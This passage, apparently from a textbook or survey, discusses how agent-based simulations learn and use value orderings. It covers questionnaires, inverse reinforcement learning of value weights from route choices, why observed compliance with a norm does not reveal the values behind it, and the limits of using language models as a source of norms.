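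| Numbering | Weights (health, belonging, lawfulness) | Score of the law | Score of the friends' norm | At the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 | doesn't smoke |
| 0 to 5 | 0.29, 0.57, 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.20 | smokes |

He ticked the same boxes both times, so nothing about him has changed. A designer who uses questionnaire answers should therefore rely on their order, or check that the result doesn't depend on how the answers are converted to weights.

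Designers can also choose the ordering themselves. The simulation then shows what would follow if people had that ordering, but not whether anyone does.

Even an accurate questionnaire may not predict what people do. Kennedy (2022), in *Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support*, discusses the "value-action gap", as when people who support environmental sustainability take short flights because they are cheap or convenient. Biases explain part of this gap. People give more weight to information they can see, and a ticket price is easier to see than emissions. Kennedy concludes that AI systems should not learn values from people's general behaviour or from text such as social media. Instead, stakeholders should work out the values with the designers, who write them into the system as rules. The system can then check a proposed journey against the rules and explain any conflict.

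This makes sense for an assistant, since someone who wants help to fly less doesn't want a program that has learned to book flights. It makes less sense for a simulation of air travel, whose agents should fly as often as people do. A modeller could give the agents the ordering that people report, but would then have to add the factors that make people act against it, such as time pressure or habit.

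### Learning values from choices

Despite Kennedy's warning, a program can try to infer values from an agent's choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this in two stages. The program first learns what each value means in a given setting, which corresponds to the table of effects. It then learns how much weight a particular agent gives each value.

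Their running example is a driver with two routes. Less negative numbers are better:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

Although this driver cares more about efficiency, he takes the highway because it is only slightly slower and saves a lot of fuel. The weights depend on the units. If the program measured time in minutes instead of hours, the efficiency numbers would be 60 times as large, and the efficiency weight would have to shrink by the same factor.

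For the first stage, experts compare pairs of routes with respect to one value at a time. Each comparison has a degree *y* between 0 and 1:

```
y = exp(A(route 1)) / (exp(A(route 1)) + exp(A(route 2)))
```

*A* is how well a route serves the value, and *exp* is the exponential function. For the city centre compared with the highway, *y* is 0.57 on efficiency, a slight advantage, and 0.31 on sustainability, a clear disadvantage. A neural network adjusts its estimate of *A* until it reproduces these degrees. The experts have to say how much better a route is because the second stage adds up the values, and "better" or "worse" alone would not show whether a gain in one value makes up for a loss in another.

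The second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it. The program guesses a set of weights, simulates a driver with those weights, and compares that driver with the real one. In simplified form, it then corrects each weight:

```
new weight(v) = old weight(v)
                + step size × (total of v in the observed behaviour
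                               − total of v in the simulated behaviour)
```

If the observed driver saves more fuel than the simulated one, the program raises the weight of sustainability. It repeats this until the two drivers behave alike.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds. In the first, a burning building, firefighters weigh professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives above all else). The program recovered their weights to within about 0.002 and predicted which of two random courses of action a firefighter would prefer in over 99% of cases. In the second, a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai, drivers weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Simulated drivers using what the program learned took the same routes as the original drivers, except where several routes were equally good.

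These results come from favourable conditions. The program received each agent's complete policy, meaning how it would act in every situation, whereas an observer of real drivers sees only some of their trips. The first stage used 7,000 comparisons for each value on the roads and 10,000 in the fire. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that far fewer can be enough when a value depends linearly on the features of a route. With three features, four well-chosen routes would do, but in practice nobody knows beforehand whether the relationship is linear.

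A related method groups agents with similar values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) simulated 28 drivers who had 14 different sets of weights for reaching their destination, safety and comfort. The program sorted the drivers into four to six groups, and each group's weights predicted about 91% of its members' preferences in new comparisons. A modeller could use such groups to fill a simulated society without measuring everyone's values. But the program learned some values better than others, and it agreed with the drivers about which of two drives was more comfortable only about 75% of the time.

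### Why compliance doesn't reveal the ordering

In the example with two routes, a driver takes the highway if sustainability has any weight above 0.27 and efficiency has the rest. A single highway trip therefore can't show whether the driver cares only about sustainability or also about efficiency. It rules out only drivers who give sustainability a weight below 0.27.

It may not even rule those out. Suppose the city fines cars that enter the centre, and the expected fine feels as bad to the driver as 0.5 units of lost time. A driver who cares only about efficiency then scores the centre at −2.3 and the highway at −2.1, so he takes the highway. A program that doesn't account for the fine would infer that he cares about sustainability. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues allow for this by including the effects of norms, such as the chance of a penalty, in their model of the world. That works only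 if the modeller already knows which norms are in force.

More observations help, but not if two values always point the same way. On the simulated roads, the faster roads also tend to use less fuel. The program then reproduced the routes with the wrong weights:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
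| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |

The order of the values came out right in all four rows, which is reassuring for a filter that uses only the order. For a filter that adds up scores, the errors in the weights matter when a new norm affects the two values differently. For example, a norm that drivers must switch off the engine at red lights might promote sustainability by 0.8, demote efficiency by 0.2 and leave comfort unchanged. With the actual weights of the driver in the first row, who doesn't care about sustainability, this norm scores −0.13 and fails, but with the learned weights it scores 0.03 and passes. The program would therefore misjudge his attitude to the norm, even though it predicted his routes correctly.

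The table of effects can also hide errors. A program that assumes everyone considers electric cars green would infer that someone who avoids them because of their batteries' environmental impact doesn't care about the environment. The method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues requires people to agree roughly on what each value means, which they acknowledge may not happen in a multicultural society. They also assume that agents choose by their values and use other considerations only to break ties. A driver who takes fast routes because she is late every morning would therefore seem to value efficiency. Weights in their model can't be negative, so someone hostile to a value can appear indifferent to it but not opposed.

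Observed compliance with a norm raises the same problem. Suppose four guests in a café all want to smoke, and each has a single reason not to. They look alike while the city enforces the ban and nobody else smokes, but not when the circumstances change:

| Reason not to smoke | Inspectors stop coming | The city repeals the ban | The city repeals the ban and other guests light up |
|---|---|---|---|
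| The staff's health | doesn't smoke | doesn't smoke | doesn't smoke |
| Respect for the law | doesn't smoke | smokes | smokes |
| Fear of the fine | smokes | smokes | smokes |
| Conformity | doesn't smoke | doesn't smoke | smokes |

A researcher who saw all three changes could tell the guests apart, but even a year of observations under an enforced ban would not help. Real guests probably have several of these reasons at once, so they are harder to tell apart.

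Researchers can rarely get a law repealed, so the practical alternative is to ask people to compare options they don't normally face. Comparisons can also cover options a person would never choose. If someone always picks *a* over *b* and *c*, his behaviour doesn't show which of *b* and *c* he prefers, but he can say so. In the study of whole societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have the program request new comparisons as it learns, based on the behaviour it has learned so far. For the drivers on the simulated roads, the most useful questions would be about slow routes that save fuel and fast routes that waste it. The answers again describe hypothetical choices, so Kennedy's gap between what people say and what they do applies here too.

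### Language models as a source of norms and values

A language model could help with each of the three inputs by turning a statute into ADICO statements, listing the customs that people have written about in a given place, or estimating how a norm affects each value. A designer can check each entry before an agent uses it. The list of customs would need the most checking, because people seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted. Kennedy's objection to learning values from text also applies, because a model trained on what people write may pick up their prejudices along with their values.

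Another way to use a language model is to ask it to settle the conflict itself. Given a description of the café, the model might answer that the smoker should obey the law. This answer doesn't reveal an ordering of values, because the model may have weighed health against loyalty, or it may only have repeated its training text, as the generative agents may have done. The model can give reasons if asked, but they may not be the ones that produced the answer.

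Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, objects more broadly to judging AI systems by their behaviour. He argues that a system must understand norms, act intentionally and answer for what it does to fully respect them, and that current studies test only behaviour. A BDI agent with a value filter wouldn't meet this standard either. But Sifakis also argues that trust in an agent should depend on how it uses its knowledge to make decisions, which a researcher can inspect in an agent with an explicit filter.

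To combine the two, a designer could have the language model fill in the table of effects and keep the ordering and the filter in separate code. A researcher can check this design by swapping only health and loyalty in the ordering. The friends' norm should then pass where it failed before, and a norm that affects neither value should get the same result. A researcher can also test a language model that judges the case directly, by describing a smoker with the opposite priorities and seeing whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the description has influenced the answer, but the researcher still doesn't know whether the model would apply the same priorities to the next norm.
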